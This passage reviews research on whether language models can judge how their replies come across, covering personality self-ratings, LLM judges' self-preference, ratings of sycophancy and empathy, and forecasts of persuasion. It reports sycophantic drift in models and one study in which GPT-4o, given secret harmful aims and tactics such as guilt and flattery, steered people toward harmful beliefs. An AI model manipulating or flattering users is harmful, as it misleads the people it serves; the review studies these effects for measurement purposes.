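| Extraversion | 4.86 | 1.32 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| Agreeableness | 4.56 | 1.75 | 4.20 | 1.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.68 | 1.44 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 4.85 | 1.06 | 2.90 | 1.80 |
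| Openness | 4.83 | 1.45 | 3.43 | 3.23 |

The extraverted and introverted interviewers rated themselves 3.5 points apart on a five-point scale, but users rated them only 0.3 points apart, which could easily be chance. Agreeableness was the exception, and users could plainly tell the kind interviewers from the unkind ones. Across all the tasks, the correlation between self-ratings and users' ratings was 0.58 for agreeableness and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other traits.

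When Zou and colleagues collected the self-ratings, they gave GPT-4o its personality description again and told it to respond in a way that "matches this description". A model told to be extremely energetic will then agree that it is full of energy, however it behaves in an interview. The self-ratings therefore mostly show that GPT-4o understood the adjectives, not that it misjudged its own manner. The study does show that an instruction about personality can have a large effect on self-ratings and almost no effect on users' impressions, a difference that a developer would miss by checking a chatbot's personality only with a questionnaire.

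The correlations may also be lower than they would have been with more raters, since each chatbot had only one and Zou and colleagues didn't correct for this. If two users' ratings of a chatbot's extraversion would correlate at 0.2, close to what Connelly and Ones found for strangers judging someone only from their writing, the highest correlation we could expect would be about 0.45, and an observed 0.20 would be nearly half of that. However, unreliable raters can't explain the pattern in the table, because averaging over ten users removes much of the noise and the extraversion gap is still a small fraction of the gap in the self-ratings.

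Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, compared self-ratings with observers' ratings. They assigned each of 100 GPT-4o agents a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait. Each agent then talked with 15 other GPT-4o agents playing its friends, relatives and colleagues, and each of these observers filled in a questionnaire about the agent based on their conversations. As in the earlier study, the agents still had their instructions in view when they rated themselves. The agents' self-ratings correlated with their assigned levels at 0.93 to 0.97.

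Huang and Hadfi also collected human ratings for 16 cases, with two people reading the conversations in each.

| Trait | Self-ratings vs people | Observers vs people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The observers' rankings of the agents matched people's better than the self-ratings did on three traits and about equally well on the other two. Their scores were also closer to people's on all five traits, differing by 0.4 to 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.4 for the self-ratings. But with only 16 cases, a correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.86, so most of the differences between the columns could be chance.

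The observers also rated the agents 0.91 points more agreeable, on average, than the agents rated themselves. Huang and Hadfi speculate that training models to please users has biased the models' self-ratings, but one of their examples suggests that the training is more likely to have kept agents civil in conversation, even when they were instructed not to be. An agent called Ethan was instructed to be as disagreeable as possible, and its self-rating of 1.7 for agreeableness matched those instructions. Its observers gave it 3.0 on average, and in the conversation that Huang and Hadfi reproduce, Ethan is unadventurous but polite, and apologizes for not being more help.

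The observers were also GPT-4o, so the same model described an agent more accurately after reading its conversations than when it answered from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o evidently had some ability to tell how an agent comes across, but didn't use it when answering the self-rating questionnaire.

Zou and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-4o on 80% of their conversations, together with the users' ratings, and had it predict the ratings for the rest. Its predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.77 for agreeableness and 0.52 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.58 and 0.25 for the self-ratings. Because this copy had learned from users' ratings, its success shows that the conversations contain the relevant information, but not that GPT-4o could already use it.

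### Why the answers are so consistent

A model gives nearly the same self-description every time, even though that description predicts little about how it comes across to readers. One explanation is that models recognize what a questionnaire is measuring and give the answer that fits an AI assistant. This is the "learned description" route to a forecast, applied to a whole personality.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire results with what the models were likely to write. They used two questionnaires about values and two about the Big Five personality traits. They then took 104 real requests, each with five possible replies, and measured the probability each model assigned to each reply. Earlier research had established which values and traits each reply expressed by finding out what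 sort of people identified with it.

Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's traits or values similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for personality. The average correlation between a questionnaire and the reply probabilities was only 0.11 to 0.31. Length could distort this comparison, because a long reply is less probable than a short one whatever it expresses, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for length. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which of the replies they would identify with.

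The models were good at identifying which trait or value a questionnaire item measured. On a measure where 1 is perfect, they averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the items, but only 0.09 for the realistic replies. Song and colleagues then reworded the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewording, the trait an item measured accounted for 24% of the variation in a model's answers to the personality questionnaire, down from 49%. For the values questionnaire, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance. So at least for personality, much of the consistency in the models' answers comes from recognizing what an item measures.

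There is also evidence that models' descriptions of themselves come from the later stages of training. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Afterwards, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less on most traits.

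In Contreras's study, the models' answers stopped being consistent when the format changed. The models rated statements and also chose between responses to a scenario, and the correlation between the two scores for the same tendency averaged −0.07. Knowing that a model calls itself wordy therefore doesn't help predict whether it will choose the wordy option in a scenario. If the models had relied on a single stable picture of themselves in both formats, the scores should have agreed somewhat.

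### Naming the behavior

Han and colleagues also tested whether self-descriptions predict what a model does. Twelve models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on self-control, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy.

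One objection is that this asks too much of a personality questionnaire, because broad traits predict specific behavior poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The same researchers and one new colleague addressed this objection in a follow-up by asking models about the exact behavior that the task would measure (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). Instead of "I see myself as someone who is cautious", an item might ask whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

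Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four tasks. For each model, they varied the randomness of its output, its general instructions and which of two opposite policies the questions described. This produced 54 versions of each test, and the correlations show whether a model's behavior changed across versions along with its description of itself. The questionnaire and the task were sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones.

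| Task | Self-report vs behavior, same conversation | Self-report vs behavior, separate conversations | Self-reports in the two settings | Behavior in the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, questions about specific behaviors averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure. Big Five questions scored no higher than 0.07 on any of the three, even in the same conversation. So asking about a specific behavior helps a great deal.

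But the sycophancy result shows how the question can produce the behavior it seems to predict. When the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the models described themselves much as before (0.59), but their behavior was unrelated to their earlier behavior (−0.02), and their stated intentions did not predict it. A model that has just endorsed standing by its own view is more likely to do so a moment later because its answer is still in the conversation.

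The correlation for honesty was stronger, at 0.53. The task tested whether a model's confidence in its answers was accurate and steady, and models' stated attitudes to careful confidence predicted this even across conversations. For implicit bias, the correlation was strong but in the wrong direction. The stronger a model's stated intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its word associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, but anyone who took the model's statement at face value would be misled.

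With the tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across separate conversations. This fits Contreras's findings. Contreras's statements were about things chatbots do, but they concerned typical behavior, and the models responded to them in different conversations from the ones readers saw. Kocielnik and colleagues found that most models' self-reports stop predicting behavior under these conditions.

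Neither study asked anyone how the models came across. A model could correctly predict that it will hold to its opinion and still be unable to predict whether people will find it principled or stubborn.

### What a questionnaire can test

The questionnaires had models describe themselves, not predict how other people see them. Contreras's had models rate their "typical behavior", and the Big Five items are about what one is like. In people the difference may not matter much. Kenny and DePaulo argue that people guess how others see them largely from how they see themselves. Nobody has shown that models do the same, so a model might call itself cautious and still predict, if asked, that readers will find it reckless.

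A model also has less evidence about itself than a person does. A person filling in a questionnaire can remember years of conversations and how people reacted. A model given a questionnaire in a new conversation remembers none of its earlier ones, so it has to rely on whatever training has taught it about itself. It may also know little about the other models in the study. To say whether it is more verbose than average, it would need some idea of how much the average model writes. A low correlation across models could therefore reflect models' ignorance of each other as well as of themselves.

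For these reasons, Contreras's average correlation of 0.09 is good evidence that self-descriptions are a poor guide to how models come across, but weak evidence against an outward self-model. When shown a blunt reply, a model might predict that readers will find it cold, yet be unable to estimate how often it writes such replies. Huang and Hadfi's observer results give some support to this, since GPT-4o did better when it had conversations to read. A high correlation would have been just as hard to interpret, because models could have produced it by repeating accurate descriptions learned in training.

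Contreras's materials would allow a more direct test with two small changes. First, each model could predict how guarded or verbose readers will find its replies to the 20 requests, once after seeing only the requests and again after seeing the replies too. If its predictions were much better the second time, its main difficulty would be predicting what it writes rather than how readers react. Second, each model could make the same predictions for the other 24 models, which would show whether it has any information about itself that the others lack.

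## Models' ratings of their own tone compared with readers' ratings

A model can rate one of its own replies for warmth, empathy or flattery without knowing how it usually writes, which it would need to know to answer a questionnaire about itself. Comparing its rating with people's ratings of the same reply is an almost direct test of whether it knows how its writing comes across to readers. The test isn't fully direct because researchers nearly always ask the model to judge the text rather than predict what readers will think of it. Very few studies have collected both sets of ratings.

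### Relationship advice

Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, did so with two small commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered 2,400 requests for advice about romantic relationships, consisting of 300 problems phrased in eight ways. In one problem, the user still feels jealous despite a partner's constant reassurance. After each reply, the researchers asked "Are you sure?" and collected a second reply, which gave them 9,600 replies from the two models.

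The judges were the two authors and Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic. The researchers also labeled the replies themselves. Each label was a yes or no on three questions, with a yes counting as a sign of sycophancy:

- **Validation:** Does the reply affirm the user's feelings?
- **Indirectness:** Does it make suggestions ("You might want to try") instead of telling the user what to do?
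- **Framing:** Does it accept the user's assumptions without challenging them?

The table averages the results over the eight phrasings and both replies. The three middle columns give the share of replies that people labeled yes minus the share that the model labeled yes, so a negative number means the model used that label more often. The last column is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction.

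| Judge | Author of the replies | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | −0.14 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.23 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | 0.06 | 0.28 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5 Mini | −0.47 | −0.33 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
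| Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 3 Flash | −0.43 | −0.72 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

(Choi and colleagues give conflicting figures for one of Gemini's gaps on its own replies, which could be −0.63 or 0.24. The table uses 0.24, which fits Gemini's other scores. The overall average is 0.16 either way.)

On all three questions, GPT-5 Mini's ratings were closer to people's when it rated its own replies than when it rated Gemini's. Choi and colleagues write that Gemini, in contrast, rated GPT-5 Mini's replies more accurately than its own. Their figures clearly support this only for framing. On indirectness, Gemini's ratings were much closer to people's when it rated its own replies, and the average gap between its ratings and people's was also slightly smaller for its own replies.

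Cross-rating, in which every judge rates both authors' replies, is the right design because it can separate a model's advantage on its own text from general skill at judging tone. GPT-5 Mini's ratings were further from readers' ratings on Gemini's replies than on its own, so it isn't simply a good judge of any text. Gemini's ratings of GPT-5 Mini's replies were further from readers' ratings than GPT-5 Mini's were, so those replies aren't simply easy to judge. On average, the two models' ratings were 0.07 closer to readers' ratings on their own replies than on each other's.

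Privileged access could produce an advantage like this, but the indirectness results suggest a simpler explanation. Here is the share of first replies that each judge called indirect.

| Judge | GPT-5 Mini's replies | Gemini 3 Flash's replies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 64% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 19% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 97% | 97% |

People rated GPT-5 Mini's replies indirect more than twice as often as Gemini's, but none of the models' ratings showed a difference close to that size. Gemini rated few replies indirect and GPT-5 Mini rated most of them indirect, regardless of which model wrote them. Each model's ratings of its own replies roughly matched people's because its general standard happened to suit its own style. That standard may come from the same training as the model's writing style, but this would be a fixed habit of judgment, not insight into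 a particular reply. The models' ratings were closer to people's for replies to "Are you sure?", where the difference between the two models' replies was 38 percentage points in people's ratings, 27 in Gemini's and about 24 in GPT-5 Mini's. Claude 3 Haiku's ratings still showed no difference.

The study also has thousands of replies from only two models, and the number of models matters more here than the number of replies. If chance alone decided whether each model was better at judging its own replies or the other's, both would be better at judging their own a quarter of the time. The gaps also measure only bias, so they don't show whether the judges and people said yes to the same replies.

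The question about validation also doesn't match the study's definition of this kind of sycophancy, which is *excessive* reassurance. The judges were asked only whether a reply showed understanding and concern. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes about 95% of the time, which may be correct for that question.

### Breaking bad news to patients

*The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) used the same design for empathy. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote what a doctor might say when telling a patient about a diagnosis such as obesity or pancreatic cancer, for 156 combinations of patient and illness. Both models then rated all 312 speeches from 1 to 3 for *cognitive empathy* (understanding what the patient feels) and *affective empathy* (sharing the feeling). Cognitive scores were uniformly high, so the affective scores are more informative.

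| Judge | GPT-4o's speeches | Claude's speeches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.34 | 2.08 |

GPT-4o and Claude both scored GPT-4o's speeches higher than Claude's, GPT-4o by 0.33 points and Claude by 0.26. Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o inflates its ratings of itself and Claude deflates its own, but the simplest explanation is that GPT-4o's speeches expressed more feeling and that GPT-4o rated both models' speeches more generously than Claude did. That leaves only the difference between the two gaps, less than 0.1 points, for any effect of authorship, and these ratings can't show whether it comes from GPT-4o favoring itself, Claude favoring itself, or both.

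Four members of the research team rated 40 of GPT-4o's speeches, all addressed to patients with no more than a high-school education. GPT-4o rated its own speeches significantly higher than people did for every group of patients, while Claude's ratings didn't differ significantly from people's. In this case, Claude judged the speeches better than GPT-4o did. Nobody rated Claude's speeches, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have overrated them just as much.

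The order of the ratings is no more reassuring than their level. GPT-4o's and Claude's scores for affective empathy had a correlation of only 0.28 on GPT-4o's speeches and 0.46 on Claude's, so at least one of the models must have ordered the speeches poorly. (A three-point scale leaves little room for a high correlation.)

The researchers also report that people found the speeches to African women less empathetic than those to European women, and that neither model's scores showed this difference. The evidence for the claim about the models is thin. Both models also scored the speeches to African women lower, with p-values of 0.14 and 0.08 compared with 0.03 for people, and each group had only ten speeches.

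### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own text higher than equally good text by someone else. It is easy to confuse with misjudging readers. Suppose a model rates its reply about the shop lease 8 for warmth and readers rate it 5. If the model would also give 8 to another model's reply that readers rate 5, it generally overestimates how warm text seems to readers. If it would give the other reply 5, it favors its own text. A model could even prefer its own reply while correctly predicting that readers will prefer the other one.

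GPT-5 Mini's judgments are closer to people's on its own replies. Choi and colleagues describe this as self-preference, but it is accuracy, since a judge with a strong self-preference would usually be further from people on its own text.

Counting how often a model picks its own answer isn't enough to measure self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may do so because its answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore looks at cases where the judge's own answer is worse than the alternative, and compares how often the judge picks it with how often it picks an equally bad answer from a similar model. If a judge picks its own bad answers 40% of the time and the other model's bad answers 35% of the time, most of its mistakes come from the difficulty of the questions, and only five percentage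 points come from self-preference.

Models from the same developer may also favor each other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has no judge score its own outputs, but it still has to treat each judge's model family as a possible source of bias. A judge from the same family as the model it rates is therefore a poor control.

Readers' opinions have to be the standard for tone, and readers often like what models write. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which readers rated replies to someone in trouble without knowing who had written them, and judged the models' replies more empathetic than the average human reply. A model that rates its own reply above a person's may therefore be giving the same rating readers would.

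*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) shows that measuring self-preference without human ratings can be misleading. The researchers used a panel of reference judges to decide when a model had wrongly preferred its own text, then had people check every decision. People agreed with the panel in 80.2% of all cases but in only 43.8% of those it had labeled as bias. Much of the apparent self-preference may have been disagreement between the panel and human readers.

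### Self-ratings without readers

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) ran what could have been the largest test of this kind. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote five replies to 20 real workplace or personal conflicts. The same models then scored the replies on six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective."

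The models' scores ranked GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8 among the most sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least. But no people rated these replies, and Yu and Rau don't report separately how each model scored its own. The study is therefore informative about how models judge each other, but it can't show whether they know how they come across to readers.

Yu and Rau collected human ratings in an earlier phase, for a different set of texts. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", and about 1,000 people rated them. Four other models later rated the same texts. The models' scores rose with the intended level, as people's did, but didn't match people's scores. This combination of good ranking and poor calibration is familiar, although replies designed to differ this much are easy to rank.

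*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) relies even more heavily on self-ratings. The researchers had a model answer questions and, in the same output, label the stance of each answer as positive, negative or neutral. They used these labels to measure how a user's tone affects the model. People reviewed fewer than five of the 156 labels. If the model tends to rate its own answers as more balanced than readers do, this method can't detect it.

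### How well models judge other people's text

If a model judges its own reply the same way it would judge anyone else's writing, its ratings can be only as accurate as its general ability to judge tone. There is much more evidence about that ability, and it suggests that models reliably recognize large differences in tone but struggle with small ones.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire that readers of a conversation use to rate a chatbot's uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. The researchers tested it on conversations in which the chatbot was told either to flatter the user or to challenge them. In one study, 291 people each rated one of 16 conversations. Three models later rated a full set of 838 conversations.

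| Judge | Overall, flattering chatbot | Overall, challenging chatbot | Excitement, flattering chatbot | Excitement, challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.09 | 2.70 | 3.93 | 3.51 |
| GPT-4 | 4.91 | 2.62 | 4.92 | 2.76 |
| Claude | 4.73 | 2.34 | 4.53 | 2.32 |
| Gemini | 4.81 | 2.77 | 4.83 | 2.98 |

(The article is inconsistent about which versions of the models it used.)

Every model could tell the flattering chatbot from the challenging one, and Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do what human raters do. But the models exaggerated the contrast, especially for excitement. People rated the flattering chatbot 0.4 points more excited than the challenging one, while the models put the difference at around 2 points. It looks as though the models judged a chatbot to be sycophantic overall and then gave it higher scores on everything. *From Measurement to Expertise*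 (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which different models seemed to share one broad notion of empathy instead of judging its dimensions separately. A model with this habit could correctly predict that readers will find a reply fawning but wrongly predict that they will also find it enthusiastic.

The study doesn't report whether models and people agreed about individual conversations, but Kumar and colleagues tested this with text that people had written. Their 968 participants tried to comfort a chatbot playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost their job. An LLM judge scored each conversation from −12 to 12, adding points for things like acknowledging feelings and subtracting them for things like unwanted advice. Then 150 other people read pairs of conversations and picked the more empathic one.

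When two conversations' scores differed by one point, people picked the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They picked it 73% of the time when the difference was five points and 93% when it was ten. Across all 150 conversations, people's ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the judge's scores and 0.85 with a ranking based on the LLM's choices between pairs.

These results are compatible because the researchers chose conversations to cover the whole range of quality. A judge can get a high correlation on such a sample by separating the good conversations from the bad, even if it can't tell two good ones apart. A model choosing between two of its own drafts usually faces that harder task, because drafts by the same writer are likely to be close in quality. If its judgment is no finer than the judge's in this study, choosing the draft with the slightly higher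 score may be no better than choosing at random.

The participants also rated themselves, which provides a human comparison for models' self-ratings. After each conversation, 87% said that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the LLM judge rated only 9% as having done so effectively. People also couldn't reliably tell which of their conversations had gone well, since their self-ratings had a correlation of at most about 0.16 with the judge's scores. The judge was an LLM, not the person on the receiving end, so some of the mismatch could be due to errors in its scores.

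### Human-like tone without asking

A model's probabilities can contain information about tone even if nobody asks it for a rating. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human a text sounds with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The score for a text $s$ is

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{"He said" or "She said"},\ s)}{P(\text{"It said"},\ s)}.$$

"Hello!" gets a positive score because it is much more likely to follow "She said" than "It said", while a piece of computer code gets a negative score.

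Four annotators labeled 120 texts as human-like or not, and the texts they called human-like scored significantly higher. GPT-2 had no preference training, so the result supports the idea that pretraining alone can teach a model something about how text comes across. However, GPT-2 didn't write the texts, and the result doesn't show that it could have answered a question about tone.

Cheng and colleagues then applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from data on people's preferences and chatbot use. People tended to prefer the less human-like reply. In a smaller study, readers complained that phrases like "happy to help" made replies longer and less informative. Human-like text also tended to score higher for warmth, so readers won't necessarily prefer a reply that a model correctly predicts they will find warm.

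### Telling someone they are wrong

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of sycophancy partly measure tact, because they usually treat softening a criticism as a fault. The researchers took comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had a model rewrite comments that said yes to be more *receptive*, which means showing a willingness to engage with the other person's view while still disagreeing. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but LLM judges scored the rewritten comments much higher for sycophancy, including on validation, indirectness and framing, the qualities that Choi and colleagues measured. So when GPT-5 Mini's advice scores high on indirectness, it may be tactful rather than sycophantic.

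Isley and colleagues next asked 200 people to compare original replies with receptive versions that reached the same verdict. People rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. The difference was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, among those who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, so the preference didn't come from sympathy with that person's side. All of these readers were onlookers, and someone who was in the conflict may react differently to hearing that they behaved badly.

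For replies that models had written, the gain was only 0.13 points. Each model had rewritten its own replies, and the researchers' automated measure, an LLM judge, scored the rewrites as 2.2 standard deviations more receptive, compared with 2.7 for the human comments. A change in tone that the judge scored as large thus made almost no difference to readers. Isley and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' originals were already receptive enough. The automated measure is also imperfect, with a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings of receptiveness.

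Readers like tact but not flattery. In the human phase of Yu and Rau's study, people's trust in replies and their ratings of the replies' competence rose as the tone went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell as it became sycophantic. To write replies that are well received, a model therefore has to recognize the point at which readers will find its support sycophantic.

When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, the models also took the user's side more often, even though they had not been told to flatter. On a measure where 0.5 means it makes no difference whether the user or a neutral narrator tells the story, Claude rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini from 0.49 to 0.54. The increase almost disappeared when the models first chose a verdict and then reworded their replies. Claude then scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50, and both were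 still much more receptive than before.

Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, found a similar side effect when a model revised its own replies. In their first study, 29 people had long personal conversations with GPT-4o, and many found its sympathy formulaic. In the second, with 53 new participants, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote each reply before the user saw it, with instructions to sound more natural and avoid agreeing indiscriminately. The replies did sound more natural, but phrases expressing agreement became 98% more frequent when the chatbot had a personality like the user's, and 25% more frequent when it had the opposite personality. GPT-4o's review of its own replies didn't prevent this increase, even though its instructions had specifically warned against indiscriminate agreement.

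## Predicting whether readers will be persuaded

Persuasion is a more objective thing to predict than warmth, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply is warm without either being wrong. To measure persuasion, researchers can ask a person how strongly they believe a claim, show them some text, and ask again. The change in their answer is called the *belief shift*. Suppose a shopkeeper rates "Signing this lease is a good idea" at 80 out of 100, reads the chatbot's blunt reply, and then rates it at 50. The belief shift is −30, so a model that predicted −20 got the direction right but was off by 10 points.

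The measure relies on what people report. They may change their rating to seem open-minded, or answer a little differently the second time. Anthropic's 2024 study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* included a control group to help check for this. People in that group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their average shift was close to zero, so the larger shifts elsewhere in the study were probably due to the arguments.

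### Early results

The main part of that study used arguments of about 250 words, some written by people and some by Anthropic's models, for 56 policy claims. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, changed readers' ratings about as much as arguments by people did.

The researchers also had models take the readers' place, but the models' scores "did not correlate well" with human judgments. The researchers don't report how low the correlation was. They suggest it may be low because models favor their own arguments, agree too readily with any argument, or understand too little about social situations to judge persuasiveness.

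Noise in the human ratings is another possible reason. Only three people read each argument, and most shifted by one point or not at all. If the shifts of two people reading the same argument correlate at 0.1, the average of three people's shifts has a reliability of 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of only 0.5.

The finding that models write about as persuasively as people has held up. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared the two and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Models can evidently write persuasively without accurately predicting which arguments will work.

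*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result for models' judgment. The study used 833 political debates from a website where visitors voted on which side had argued more convincingly. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict 60.5% of the time, and individual voters 60.7%. Random guessing among "pro", "con" and "tie" would be right a third of the time. The study also gave models a voter's background and asked which side that voter would agree with after reading the debate. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and human crowdworkers 40%. A model's low score may therefore mean only that the task is hard for people too.

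### Predicting the effect of a conversation

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, came closer to testing whether a model can predict the effect of its own words. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK for their PUPPET dataset. Each person chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

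The researchers instructed GPT-4o to pursue a secret harmful aim with some people, such as making them depend on it or steering them towards risky investments. With others, they instructed it to pursue a secret aim that was good for the person, or only to give balanced advice. In each case, GPT-4o tailored its replies to some people's personal profiles and gave the rest generic ones. When it had either kind of secret aim, the researchers also offered it manipulative tactics such as guilt, flattery and urgency. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief.

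Four models then read each conversation, together with the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. For comparison, the last row of the table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how well someone would do by predicting that nobody changes their mind.

| Forecaster | Correlation with actual shifts | Average size of error | Root-mean-square error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
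| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| "Nobody changes" | – | 15.7 | about 23 | about −3 |

(The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large misses.)

All four models ranked people roughly correctly by how much their beliefs shifted, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those shifts. The models' root-mean-square errors were 20 to 22 points, close to the shifts' standard deviation of about 22. GPT-4o's average absolute error was 1.4 points smaller than that of a rule predicting that nobody changes. DeepSeek's was about the same as the rule's, and Gemini's and Llama's were slightly larger. Llama ranked people better than Gemini or DeepSeek did but made the largest errors, probably because it predicted bigger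 shifts than occurred.

Some of the correlation may not come from the conversations at all. A person who starts at 95 has little room to rise, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. If first and second ratings are equally spread out and correlate at $\rho$, then the correlation between the first rating and the shift is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

With $\rho$ at 0.7, this is −0.39. A forecaster who knew only the first ratings and predicted that high ones would fall and low ones would rise would then do about as well as DeepSeek. Shen and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that the conversations are informative. That is plausible, but they don't report how well such a rule would have done on their data, so their results don't show how much the conversations added.

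The transcripts also contained the participants' own messages. If someone writes "I hadn't thought of that, maybe I should", predicting that their belief has moved takes no insight into how GPT-4o's words come across. A model deciding what to say next hasn't seen the reader's reply yet. To test whether a model can predict the effect without the reply, researchers could stop each transcript just after one of GPT-4o's messages and ask for a prediction of that message's effect.

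Information about the person helped surprisingly little. When the researchers added each participant's background, personality scores and values, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and only DeepSeek's clearly improved, from 0.38 to 0.42. There may have been little to gain, since demographics and personality had almost no relation to how much people changed their minds in a study of 391 people, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026).

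### GPT-4o's forecasts for its own conversations

GPT-4o's predicted shifts were 1.3 points too low on average. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to underestimate how much people's beliefs change. However, a positive shift means more agreement with the statement and a negative one means less, so predicting too large a fall also counts as under-prediction. The reported effect size implies that agreement rose by about 3 points on average, so GPT-4o predicted an average rise of about 2 points and Llama about 6. GPT-4o's bias is small on a 100-point scale but large compared with the average effect. It is also uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from −2.5 to just below zero.

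These results don't establish that GPT-4o consistently underestimates its own influence in particular, which would be worrying. It predicted the effects of only its own conversations, so it may underestimate everyone's influence equally.

The same gap in the design makes GPT-4o's higher correlation hard to interpret. Its lead over Llama was only 0.02, and each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.05. GPT-4o was the only forecaster reading its own messages, so the lead might reflect privileged access, but GPT-4o may also just be better at predicting belief shifts in any conversation. The forecasting prompt also left out who had written the messages and what their secret aim was.

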